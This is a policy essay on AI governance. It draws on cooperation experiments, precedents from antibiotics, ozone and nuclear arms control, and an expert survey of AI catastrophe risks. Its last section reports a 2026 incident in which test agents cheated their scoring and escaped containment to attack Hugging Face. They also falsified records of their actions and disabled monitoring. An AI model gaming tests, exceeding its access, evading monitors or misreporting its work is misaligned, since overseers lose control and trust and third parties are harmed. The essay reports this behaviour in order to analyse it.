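In *Challenging Conventional Wisdom*, Waichman, Requate and colleagues (2019) ran a larger version with 510 students. In their unequal groups, three players started with €48 and three with €32, and a group that missed the target had a two-thirds chance of losing three quarters of its remaining money. They also review earlier experiments with mixed results, including those of Burton-Chellew and colleagues (2013) and Brown and Kroll (2017).

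| Experiment | Success with equal wealth | Success with unequal wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Tavoni and colleagues, no communication | 50% | 20% |
| Tavoni and colleagues, with pledges | 70% | 60% |
| Burton-Chellew and colleagues | 87% | 62% |
| Brown and Kroll, fixed risk | 60% | 70% |
| Brown and Kroll, risk depends on payments | 25% | 55% |
| Waichman and colleagues | 38% | 57% |

Unequal groups did worse in the first three rows and better in the last three, so inequality of wealth does not reliably cause failure. The size of the inequality cannot explain why Tavoni and Waichman got different results, because the rich had about 1.4 times as much as the poor in one experiment and 1.5 times as much in the other. The expected loss was also the same. The origin of the inequality might explain the difference. Waichman's players were given different sums, whereas Tavoni's poor players had already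 paid €12 each while the rich had paid nothing. Resentment about how the inequality arose may do more damage than its size, but these two experiments are not enough to show that.

The behaviour of the rich players in Tavoni's experiment fits this reading. In unequal groups that later succeeded, they gave an average of €3.17 in the fourth round, their first free choice, compared with €2.06 in groups that failed. By the end, rich and poor players in the successful groups had each contributed about €20. Afterwards, 90% of the poor players but only 62% of the rich agreed that the rich should contribute more in the rounds they controlled.

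Countries also differ in how much a disaster would hurt them. Waichman and colleagues tested groups in which the poorer players stood to lose 90% of their money and the richer ones 60%. Self-interested players should pay nothing in that situation, yet 59% of the groups succeeded. But Burton-Chellew and colleagues had found that groups did considerably worse when the rich faced a lower risk than the poor. The evidence therefore conflicts on groups whose richer members are less at risk. This may be the case that matters most for AI, since the countries with the leading companies are also likely to be the best able to protect themselves.

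A group can also avoid disaster in a way that hurts its poorer members, which in the OECD's terms is safety at the expense of inclusion. For *When Fairness Is Not Enough* (2023), Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues recruited 240 people online and put them in groups of four. Each group had two rich players with £20 each and two poor players with £10 each, and needed to raise £30. Before playing, participants thought on average that a rich player should give £7.50 and a poor one about £4, which would have raised only £23. Between 75% and 90% of groups still succeeded, depending on how players got their money, mainly because poor players gave more than people considered fair. Poor players contributed 62% of their wealth and rich players 48%. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, rose from 0.17 to 0.30 in successful groups and to 0.20 in failed ones before any losses. *Resource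 heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018), which repeated Milinski's 90% game with starting sums from €20 to €60, supports the same conclusion.

### Promises and warnings

Some of Tavoni's groups could announce twice during the game how much they planned to pay. The announcements were not binding, but players largely kept to them, and the success rate of unequal groups rose from two in ten to six in ten. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) also finds that communication helps, even in culturally mixed groups, although it does not sway genuine free riders.

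The players in all of these games knew exactly how much they had to pay, whereas nobody knows how much caution is enough for AI. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports an experiment on this problem with 240 people at an Australian university. They played in groups of six, with $40 per player, and would lose 90% of whatever remained if their group missed the threshold. When the players knew that the threshold was $120, nine groups in ten paid at least that much. When they knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, three groups in ten paid $120 or more.

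Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups unexpectedly received a warning that narrowed the range. Narrowing it to between $84 and $156 barely helped, with four in ten groups reaching $120. When the range was $108 to $132, seven in ten did, but with so few groups the improvement was not statistically significant. Only two of those ten groups raised the $132 ($22 per player) that would have made them completely safe.

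Hurlstone and colleagues built on a one-round experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, in which groups had to buy enough poker chips to avoid a loss. Of the groups that knew they needed 150 chips, 80% succeeded. When the number lay between 145 and 155, 40% did, and when it could be anywhere from 140 to 160, none did. If governments react similarly, a safety test showing only that a model might be dangerous will change little. Few AI tests can locate a danger as precisely as the 150-chip target did.

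### What the games leave out

Martin, Timmons and Lunn (2026), in *How well do economic games model collective climate action?*, reviewed 165 studies, including 67 of threshold games. They consider these games a good match for treaty negotiations, but list seven ways in which economic games differ from real climate policy. One that matters especially for AI is that players usually cooperate by giving money, whereas much of climate policy requires people to stop doing something profitable. AI safety often requires the same, as when a company delays a model that customers want. They cite tentative evidence that groups find it harder to reach the target when players can also take money from the common account. Of the 165 studies, 92 used only students.

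In these experiments, a player who holds back saves some money but gains no power over the others, whereas the winner in the AI race model may gain such power. The experiments therefore probably overstate how well bitter rivals would cooperate. AI strategy games do let players win power over others, but most of the world usually has no team in them.

Even the poorest player in a threshold game takes part, sees what the others pay and holds money that the group needs. A country without data centres or AI companies may have none of these advantages in negotiations about frontier models. The experiments therefore provide evidence about unequal wealth but not about exclusion, for which real agreements are better evidence.

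### Antibiotics

Antimicrobial resistance, in which bacteria and other microbes stop responding to medicines, is the closest existing case of failure on both safety and inclusion. Every course of antibiotics gives resistant bacteria an advantage, so wider access makes the drugs less effective for future patients. Yet the world has neither kept antibiotics effective nor made them widely available to those who need them. People and farms overuse them, while many patients with serious infections cannot get the right ones.

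Resistant infections directly caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021, according to the University of Oxford (2024). That was slightly fewer than the 1.2 million in 2019, but social distancing and other disease control during the pandemic caused the fall, so it is poor evidence of better antibiotic policy. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, which contributed to forecasts of future deaths, expects 1.91 million direct deaths in 2050. It also expects annual deaths in which resistance plays some part to rise from 4.71 million to 8.22 million.

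Lack of access accounts for a large share of the preventable deaths. IHME (2024) estimates that better care for severe infections and better access to antibiotics could together prevent 92 million deaths between 2025 and 2050. New antibiotics against one important group of bacteria could prevent 11 million. The larger figure does not separate the effect of access to antibiotics from that of better hospital care, but it suggests that new drugs alone would leave most of the problem unsolved.

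WHO's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026) reports that 173 countries have plans to fight antimicrobial resistance, up from 79 in 2017. Only 22% of countries report that they have both funded their plan and fully carried it out. In 2023, about one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections was resistant. World leaders adopted a declaration on resistance at the United Nations in 2024, but *Governments Asked To Recommit To Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance At Ministerial Meeting* (Fletcher, 2026) reported that action was lagging far behind it.

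A lack of laboratory capacity damages both safety and access. Only 36% of countries report having a national reference laboratory equipped to test the bacteria and fungi that WHO selected, far below the target of 80% by 2030. Doctors who cannot test have to guess, so some patients take antibiotics they do not need, which encourages resistance, and others receive drugs that will not work. This real-world example supports the idea that a lack of capacity can cause safety to fail, which the models of AI only suggested.

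The usual design features are all weak or missing in the response to antibiotic resistance. Poorer countries have no large, dependable fund for laboratories and treatment, and a government that misses its targets faces no penalty. Monitoring is weakest where it would be most useful. Substitutes are scarce partly because a company that develops a new antibiotic sells very little of it, since doctors should keep it in reserve. But even excellent governance could not stop bacteria from evolving, so some of these deaths are not failures of policy.

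### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 achieved both safety and inclusion. It phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and almost all CFC production has ended. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040.

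Developing countries had used little of these gases but wanted refrigerators. The protocol gave them ten extra years to comply, and from the early 1990s a Multilateral Fund covered the added cost of switching. The fund has since paid out more than $4 billion, some of it for small national offices that track imports and report on progress. Rich and developing countries each hold seven seats on its executive committee, and a contested vote needs a majority of both groups. In the terms used for AI, developing countries kept access to the product, gained capacity and had a real say in decisions.

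Substitutes for CFCs contributed most to safety under the Montreal Protocol. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, resisted controls for years but came to support international limits when it expected to sell alternatives. Payments to developing countries did the most for inclusion and made the agreement universal, since China and India joined only after governments had agreed on a fund to provide them. Members could not trade CFCs with countries outside the protocol, so a company gained little by moving to such a country.

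In 2018 scientists monitoring the atmosphere reported that it contained more of one banned gas than official figures could explain. They traced much of the excess to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities there took action. The scientists could measure the air from other countries, so they did not need permission to enter factories. Many of the substitutes for the banned gases warm the climate, however, and in 2016 governments amended the protocol to reduce some of them too.

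### Nuclear weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered help with civilian nuclear technology to the states that gave up nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers also promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

States without nuclear weapons have largely kept their commitment under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb within about a decade, but only nine have it today. South Africa dismantled its weapons and joined the treaty in 1991. There have been a few serious failures. Iraq and Libya ran secret weapons programmes as members, and North Korea withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

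The nuclear powers have a weaker record under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Global stockpiles have fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, but all five powers still have nuclear weapons, and China is building more. Many countries have received civilian nuclear help in medicine, farming and research, but only about 30 countries generate nuclear power, and suppliers restrict the most sensitive technology. In 2008 the suppliers also agreed to civilian trade with India, which had never accepted the treaty's limits. Many states that had kept their promises under the treaty supported a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2017, which none of the nuclear powers has signed. The result is a fair degree of safety, partial access to the technology and a very unequal say in how it is governed.

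The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has worked mainly through monitoring. The International Atomic Energy Agency counts nuclear material and inspects the sites that hold it, so most members can trust that their neighbours are not secretly building weapons. Penalties depend on the UN Security Council, where the five nuclear powers recognised by the treaty have vetoes. American promises of protection also helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons, because they gave countries such as Germany and Japan less reason to build them.

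Sharing the technology also had risks. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Stafford and Trager's model treats shared knowledge as a way to sustain a bargain, but that knowledge may also help the recipient leave it.

### How much carries over to AI

*Future Trends in Global AI Governance* (Schiff, 2026) compares AI governance with the regimes for aviation, climate change, organic food and open-source software. It considers how centralised each regime is, how strictly it is enforced, how easily it adapts, whether private companies lead it, and how many social concerns it includes. AI governance does not currently resemble any of the four closely.

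Aviation has the strictest regime. A UN agency sets standards for more than 190 states and audits their compliance. National authorities enforce the standards, although poorer countries have fewer resources to enforce them. Climate agreements rely on shared goals that each country pursues in its own way, and most countries have missed their targets. Private auditors check organic food producers, who may choose and pay the auditors themselves. Open-source developers share their work but have no formal enforcement.

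Schiff finds that AI governance most resembles the climate regime, with shared principles, national flexibility and little enforcement. Monitoring is more mixed, because AI companies also publish voluntary reports and hire private auditors, as organic producers do. The climate comparison is discouraging for both safety and inclusion. Weak enforcement threatens safety, and Schiff adds that unequal power disadvantages low-income countries even in a regime designed to include nearly everyone.

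AI also changes faster than these other technologies, and Schiff warns that precedent may therefore offer few lessons. That warning applies more to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has always defined a nuclear power as a state that tested a weapon before 1967, than to the Montreal Protocol, whose members can tighten limits on gases already covered without ratifying a new treaty each time. An AI agreement could similarly let a technical body revise its tests, though a body that meets once a year would still be slow for models that improve every few months. Schiff also notes that European legislators changed the AI Act fairly quickly when generative AI arrived, and several countries soon set up safety institutes.

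The fact that private companies lead AI development is a smaller obstacle than it seems, since private companies also made CFCs. But a chemical company could replace a dangerous gas with a safer one and keep its customers. In AI, the skills that make a model valuable, such as finding flaws in software, may be the same ones that make it dangerous. A safer model could still replace a dangerous one if buyers could recognise it and the law favoured it, but that requires auditors whom the developers do not choose.

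Copying is the hardest problem. Inspectors can visit an enrichment plant and scientists can detect a gas in the air, but someone can copy a model's weights in hours without leaving anything to measure from outside. Nuclear-style monitoring might work for the large data centres that train frontier models, but it would do little about an open-weight model already on thousands of computers. Such a model is more like a resistant strain, which nobody can recall either. Easy copying is an advantage for inclusion, however. The Multilateral Fund had to pay for new factory equipment, whereas another country can receive a copy of a model for almost nothing, so funding could go to computing power, trained staff and data in local languages.

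The Montreal Protocol's practice of paying for local capacity seems the easiest to transfer to AI. It does not depend on a substitute for AI or on slow technical change, and the lack of laboratories for antimicrobial resistance shows what can happen without it. The political conditions are harder to reproduce. Rich countries paid partly because refrigerators in China and India could have damaged the ozone layer over Europe and North America, so China and India could refuse to join until they were offered money. Countries without data centres cannot make a comparable threat, unless the leading powers come to see scams, cyberattacks and unreported accidents in those countries as a danger to themselves.

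## Expert surveys and forecasts

Experts on AI can estimate how likely its risks are, whereas the scenarios come without probabilities and the experiments and past agreements involve other dangers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts how likely various AI risks were to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. The estimates are high, but the survey didn't ask about the worst case itself, so working out what the answers imply for it requires some arithmetic and a few assumptions.

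### How the panel worked

Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, a survey with several rounds in which anonymous experts see one another's answers and may revise their own. The experts gave their first ratings in September 2025. In October and November they saw charts of the whole panel's ratings, read other members' reasons and AI-written summaries, and could change their answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

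The study covered 24 kinds of risk, which an earlier project had distilled from 1,725 risks in 74 published frameworks. Members rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters varied from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems that nobody can interpret.

For each risk, members divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, once for each of two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations continue what they already do and add no further measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make sensible, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

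Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm in any of eight other areas, such as a global collapse of democracy or of privacy. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, members had to use the highest level that applied, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study with the University of Queensland.

### What the panel expected

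Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Saeri and colleagues point out that many frameworks for managing risk, such as those for dams, would treat 10% as intolerable. These are the panel's average estimates for four of the most severe risks:

| Risk | Business as usual | 95% interval | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
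| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or an AI system's own goals. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems. "Power centralization" means that the owners of powerful AI gain power and resources while others get an unfairly small share of the benefits.

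Governance failure and inequality also matter for the worst case. Saeri and colleagues put competitive dynamics and governance failure at 14–17%, which makes governance failure about 14%, the figure in PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*. They give no interval for it in the text. One member put it at 40%, arguing that weak governance leads to races and unsafe deployment, but 155 members claimed expertise on this risk, and the average was far lower. For inequality and unemployment, the paper gives 11% with mitigations, and the estimate without them was presumably higher.

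The intervals show how much the averages might change with a different sample of similar experts, not where the true risk lies. Individual members disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophes were. Because the intervals overlap, the order of the four risks in the table is also uncertain.

The 14% is the chance that inadequate governance causes a catastrophe by 2030. That is a much narrower event than governance failing, and the worst case can occur without a catastrophe.

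The study is also poorly suited to measuring exclusion, because none of its ten areas of harm covers a lack of access to AI. If people in Malawi cannot use or build AI, that counts as a harm only when it also appears as a financial loss, discrimination or a violation of rights.

The threshold for financial harm, by contrast, is only $100 billion, less than 0.1% of the world's annual output. One member pointed out that a million software engineers earning $100,000 each would reach it by losing a year's work, even if society as a whole was flourishing. The average estimate of 21.5% may therefore mix some members' fear of mass death with others' expectation of expensive cyberattacks.

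Mitigations cut the risk estimate for competitive dynamics by more than half, but the one for power centralization by only about two fifths. One member thought that companies could easily reduce racing among themselves, for example by jointly owning an insurer that set minimum safety standards, but was less sure about races between countries. Another argued that technical measures alone would not reverse power centralization, because the companies developing AI are also the best placed to capture its benefits. Saeri and colleagues suggest competition policy and labour protections instead.

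If the panel is right, modest policies would slow the race more than they would spread the benefits, and the world might end up with some safety and little inclusion. This conclusion is tentative. Dangerous capabilities stay at 12% even with mitigations, and the study described the mitigations in a single sentence, so panel members may have imagined quite different policies. Saeri and colleagues also did not ask whether any particular measure would work.

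### Exposed to harm, but not in charge of preventing it

The panel also rated the vulnerability and responsibility of seven groups, such as developers, users and regulators, on five-point scales. Vulnerability depended on how much a group relies on AI and how badly it would suffer if something went wrong. Responsibility depended on whether the group ought to act, whether it has the skills and resources to do so, and how much it contributes to the harm.

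Users and "affected stakeholders", meaning people subject to AI decisions, scored 4 or 5 for vulnerability on nearly every risk. Affected stakeholders scored only 2 or 3 for responsibility on most risks. Developers of general-purpose AI scored 4 or 5 for responsibility on nearly every risk. "Governance actors", which include governments, regulators and standards bodies, scored 4 or 5 for responsibility on most. Companies that supply computing power and data scored lowest for vulnerability, with a 2 on most risks.

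A gap of this kind is normal. Airline passengers cannot inspect the engines, so they depend on manufacturers and regulators who can. Aviation addresses this with compulsory standards, enforcement and liability, but Saeri and colleagues consider the equivalents for AI new or missing. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, says in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) that competition gives companies and governments little incentive to slow down, so laws and treaties may become necessary.

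This finding matters for inclusion because people who cannot prevent a harm need influence over someone who can. Voters in a country with leading AI companies can at least replace the government that regulates those companies, but people elsewhere depend on foreign developers and regulators who do not answer to them. Domestic rules offer only partial protection. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* notes that a country may ban AI with dangerous capabilities and still be at risk if others do not.

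The study cannot show how large this difference between countries is, because it treats all governments as one group and the whole affected public as another. Regulators in Washington and Malawi share one responsibility score, although only the Washington regulator has authority over a frontier developer. One member called the Global South "incredibly vulnerable" to the concentration of AI resources in the North, but the scores don't separate North from South.

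The definition of vulnerability may even make people excluded from AI look safe, because it is partly based on how much they depend on AI. The panel gave low vulnerability scores to the sector that combines agriculture, mining, construction and manufacturing, and Saeri and colleagues link those scores to the sector's limited use of AI. Yet limited use is the problem for a farmer whose foreign competitors have better forecasts and cheaper advice. Panel members could have counted this harm, since the definition also covers indirect harm, but little in the questions prompted them to.

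Members agreed much more about extremes than about the middle of the scale. Of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings, 81% met the study's standard of consensus, compared with only 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones. Members also disagreed about what responsibility means. One compared AI to knives and warned that if manufacturers were held responsible for every stabbing, they would end up selling blunt knives. Another thought regulators were no more responsible for AI harms than judges are for crimes, since a regulator's job is to hold other people responsible. These disputes are largely about values, so more evidence would not settle them.

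### The chance that both fail

Saeri and colleagues warn that developers and governments may weaken together. Competition penalises careful developers and encourages companies to lobby for weaker rules. If so, the failures of safety and inclusion are probably connected, and the separate estimates set limits on how often they would coincide but are not enough to calculate it.

Suppose that safety fails with probability a and inclusion with probability b. The chance that both fail cannot be greater than the smaller of the two. The chance that at least one fails is a + b minus the chance of both, and since this cannot exceed 1, the chance of both must be at least a + b − 1. It also cannot be negative, so

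max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ chance of both ≤ min(a, b).

Dangerous capabilities can stand for a failure of safety and power centralization for a failure of inclusion, although neither is a perfect match. Their probabilities are 0.215 and 0.18. These add up to less than 1, so the lower limit is zero, and the upper limit is 18%. If the two catastrophes were independent, the chance of both would be 0.215 × 0.18, or 3.9%. Other pairs give similarly wide ranges:

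| Pair of catastrophes | Lowest | If independent | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities and power centralization | 0% | 3.9% | 18% |
| Competitive dynamics and power centralization | 0% | 3.0% | 16.6% |
| Competitive dynamics and governance failure | 0% | 2.3% | 14% |
| Dangerous capabilities and power centralization, with mitigations | 0% | 1.3% | 11% |
| Dangerous capabilities and inequality, with mitigations | 0% | 1.3% | 11% |

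The panel's answers are therefore compatible with any chance of a double catastrophe from zero to nearly one in five. Narrowing that range would require asking how likely a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities would be if power did become catastrophically concentrated. If the answer were 50%, the chance of both would be half of 18%, or 9%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for any joint probabilities. They say that catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated, and MIT Sloan warns against combining the estimates into one overall figure.

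There are two reasons to expect a figure above 3.9%. In the race models, fear of being excluded makes rivals careless, which links the two failures. The categories also overlap, since a government that used AI to disable its opponents' computers and seize permanent power could count under both. On the other hand, concentrating power in one developer might improve safety by removing its rivals. The reasons for a higher figure seem stronger, but they don't show how much higher it should be.

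Multiplying the panel's average probabilities also underestimates the chance of two catastrophes both happening if the more worried members tend to worry about everything. Suppose one expert gives each of two catastrophes a 40% chance, another gives each 0%, and both regard the two as independent. The average for each catastrophe is 20%, and multiplying the averages gives 4%. But the first expert puts the chance of both at 16% and the second at 0%, which averages to 8%. Because the panel's members rated different sets of risks, readers cannot tell from the published averages how large this effect is.

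The lower limit becomes useful when the failures are more likely. Suppose, as an invented example, that someone gave a 70% chance to serious AI harms continuing with nobody held accountable, and a 60% chance to most countries having no real say in the rules. The probability of both would then be at least 30%, however the two were related. This is why estimates of ordinary failures would be more informative about the worst case than estimates of catastrophes.

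### Experts on governance itself

Two smaller panels dealt more directly with governance. One of them, the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures, used research, discussion and a survey of its members to identify 21 possible benefits of AI, 38 risks and 66 policy options. The OECD then worked with the group to narrow each list to ten priorities.

Seven of the ten priority risks that the OECD published in 2024 mainly concern safety and responsibility:

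- more sophisticated cyberattacks
- manipulation, disinformation and fraud
- races that leave too little investment in safety
- AI whose objectives do not match people's values
- accidents in critical systems
- invasive surveillance
- systems too opaque for anyone to be held accountable.

Two of the risks concern inclusion: the concentration of power in a few companies or countries, and worsening inequality or poverty within and between countries. The last is that governance cannot keep up with AI, which could damage both safety and inclusion. The list resembles the top of the larger panel's ranking, which supports the choice of risks, but it contains no probabilities, so it does not help estimate how likely any of them is.

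The OECD's foresight unit also worked with Hypermind, a forecasting company, to design an exercise in which the group's members would estimate the probabilities of specific benefits and risks. The unit planned to compare their estimates with those of "superforecasters", people with a good record of prediction who need not know much about AI. The June 2024 summary that announced the exercise called it experimental and said that invitations would go out in July. A large gap between the two sets of estimates would mean that at least one is badly wrong about 2030, but the comparison could not show which.

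In the survey that dealt most directly with governance, *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) questioned a European panel of 29 policymakers, academics, think-tank staff and business people in two rounds in 2024. The panellists rated how probable and desirable certain developments were, such as the EU setting up citizen panels on AI.

The experts considered the policies they most wanted, such as greater public participation, less likely to happen. This is a pessimistic view of how much say the public will have, even in a region with a comprehensive AI law and strong democratic institutions. The experts also agreed that the continued relevance of European rules would depend more on how well authorities implemented and enforced them than on the laws' scope and technical details.

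Only 22 experts took part in the first round of Ojanen and colleagues' study. Twelve of them (55%) were especially concerned about concentration of power as a risk to democratic societies, and 46% were especially concerned about disinformation. Seven of the 19 people in the second round had not answered the first, and nobody had to reconsider earlier answers. This design suited the aim of collecting a wide range of views, but it makes the exercise closer to two related surveys than to an ordinary Delphi study.

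The experts also rated probability on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", so their ratings cannot be used in a formula. None of the three sources (this survey, the OECD's list and the study of 272 experts) gives a numerical probability that countries will sign a binding AI treaty, that regulators will enforce one, or that a given share of the world's people will have access to AI.

### Who answered, and how well they predict

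Saeri and colleagues recruited experts from 37 countries, but regions were very unevenly represented. Of the 211 experts who gave their region, 91 were from North America, 76 from Europe, 17 from Asia, 15 from Oceania, 6 from the Middle East, 3 from Latin America and the Caribbean, and 2 from Africa. Africa and Latin America have more than a quarter of the world's population but supplied about 2% of the panel.

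It is hard to say how this affected the percentages, since two people cannot represent a continent's opinion. A more balanced panel might have given higher estimates for inequality, or lower ones for dangerous capabilities. The effect on the questions may be larger. Experts who work where electricity and computing power are scarce might well have asked why lack of access was not on the list of harms.

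Few members had inside knowledge of the best AI systems. Of the 227 who named their type of employer, nine worked for frontier AI companies, 12 for governments and 102 for universities. People who think AI is dangerous are also more likely to specialise in its risks and to answer a long survey about them. Of the 826 invitations that Saeri and colleagues could track, 163 (20%) led to a completed survey.

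The panel is not independent of the evidence from models and scenarios either. Many of its members co-authored the study, whose authors include The Anh Han, who developed the evolutionary race models, and employees of the Centre for Future Generations and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. When the panel worries about AI races, it partly repeats an argument that some of its members helped to make.

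The wording of the questions also affected the answers. Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold for a catastrophic financial loss from $10 billion in a pilot to $100 billion, because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. But they left the upper limit of the level below at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither level. One member wrote that AI scams had already passed the "catastrophic threshold of $20b per year", but the study has no such threshold. The study also puts permanent authoritarian rule across the world at the same level as a million deaths, although Saeri and colleagues concede that it might be closer to 100 million.

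When all the members chose the three risks that concerned them most, overreliance on AI ranked eighth, although it ranked 20th by severity. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, chosen by 26.8% of members, and power centralization ranked second, chosen by 23.5%. The high ranking of power centralization is some evidence that concern about inclusion does not depend entirely on the severity scale.

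Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because telling 24 technical risks apart requires knowledge that general forecasters lack. They acknowledge that specialists often give extreme events higher probabilities than superforecasters do. They also say their results agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, but by that standard a forecast of 3% would agree with one of 21.5%. In forecasting tournaments, estimates for an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. One of those tournaments defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths, so its estimates and the specialists' are for very different events.

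Superforecasters have not predicted AI progress better than specialists. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while specialists gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups underestimated progress, the specialists by slightly less. However, someone who predicts AI capabilities accurately may still be wrong about how much damage AI will cause, and nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes.

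Forecasts about governance would be easier to check. Legislatures pass or reject bills every year, and statistical agencies regularly count how many people are online, so forecasters could build a track record on such questions well before 2030.

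## The record on safety up to late 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had instructed them to. The damage was far smaller than in the catastrophes described in the expert surveys, but the incident tested both prevention and accountability. It is also unusually well documented, because OpenAI, outside researchers and public authorities all looked into it.

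### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It gave tasks to tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone and without internet access. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible to solve. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

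Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat. They found a place where they could leave messages for one another, pooled what they learned and got onto the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this message board in less than a week. Around 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July and obtained a limited amount of private data.

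Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main aim was to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. The attack could not have raised their scores. Many agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but their written reasoning shows that they expected a further check on how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

That written reasoning also shows that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined in anyway. More than 90% of 533 agents already active on the message board quickly took part. Some refused, and a few tried to stop others from copying private data. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained falsified records of the agent's actions. All the falsifications they found were small trials, but people who supervise agents rely on such records.

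Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They say they noted every removal that mattered to their conclusions. They could not run the main model involved, and they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that often made mistakes. Their investigation is still strong evidence about what the agents they investigated did. However, their agreement with OpenAI excluded the quality of its safeguards and planned repairs, so the investigation gives little help in judging whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

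### How OpenAI responded

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and admits it missed earlier warnings. Agents had begun leaving one another messages during training in May, and an internal team noticed some of this behavior later that month. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant it was, and they repaired the faults they had found and restarted the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company failed to act on.

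Hugging Face itself detected and stopped the intrusion, as OpenAI acknowledged in its first statement. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, six days after the attack ended. By then, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

Using the tools OpenAI already had might have mattered more than having better ones. The company runs monitors that read its agents' reasoning and look for misconduct, but it had not applied them to these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In a later experiment, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and controls that OpenAI applies to the versions customers use. These are the company's own results, and it improved its monitors after learning exactly what had gone wrong, so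 they may do less well against a different kind of incident.

As part of its response, OpenAI paused some of the training of its newest models, and its largest planned training run was still on hold at the end of August. The company now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, uses tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff must stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also training its models to report impossible tasks instead of looking for ways around them.

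In early October, however, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state cites both disclosures against the company. OpenAI deserves credit for looking for these problems and publishing them. But its repairs depend heavily on monitoring, so agents that can disable it threaten the whole plan.

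Anthropic had a similar failure the same summer, when one of its Claude models reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Because two rival companies failed to contain their own tests, the Hugging Face incident is harder to attribute to one company's carelessness.

### The lawsuit and the European inquiry

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into OpenAI and then demanded documents from the company, as his office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued OpenAI, accusing it of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and of deceiving the public about their safety.

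California has based its case on general laws that are much older than modern AI. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers a whole community. Bonta wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI operates, take away any profits from the practices at issue and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. The total penalty would depend on what the court counted as a violation. Eighty unsafe tests would come to $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI, while a million misled customers would come to $2.5 billion.

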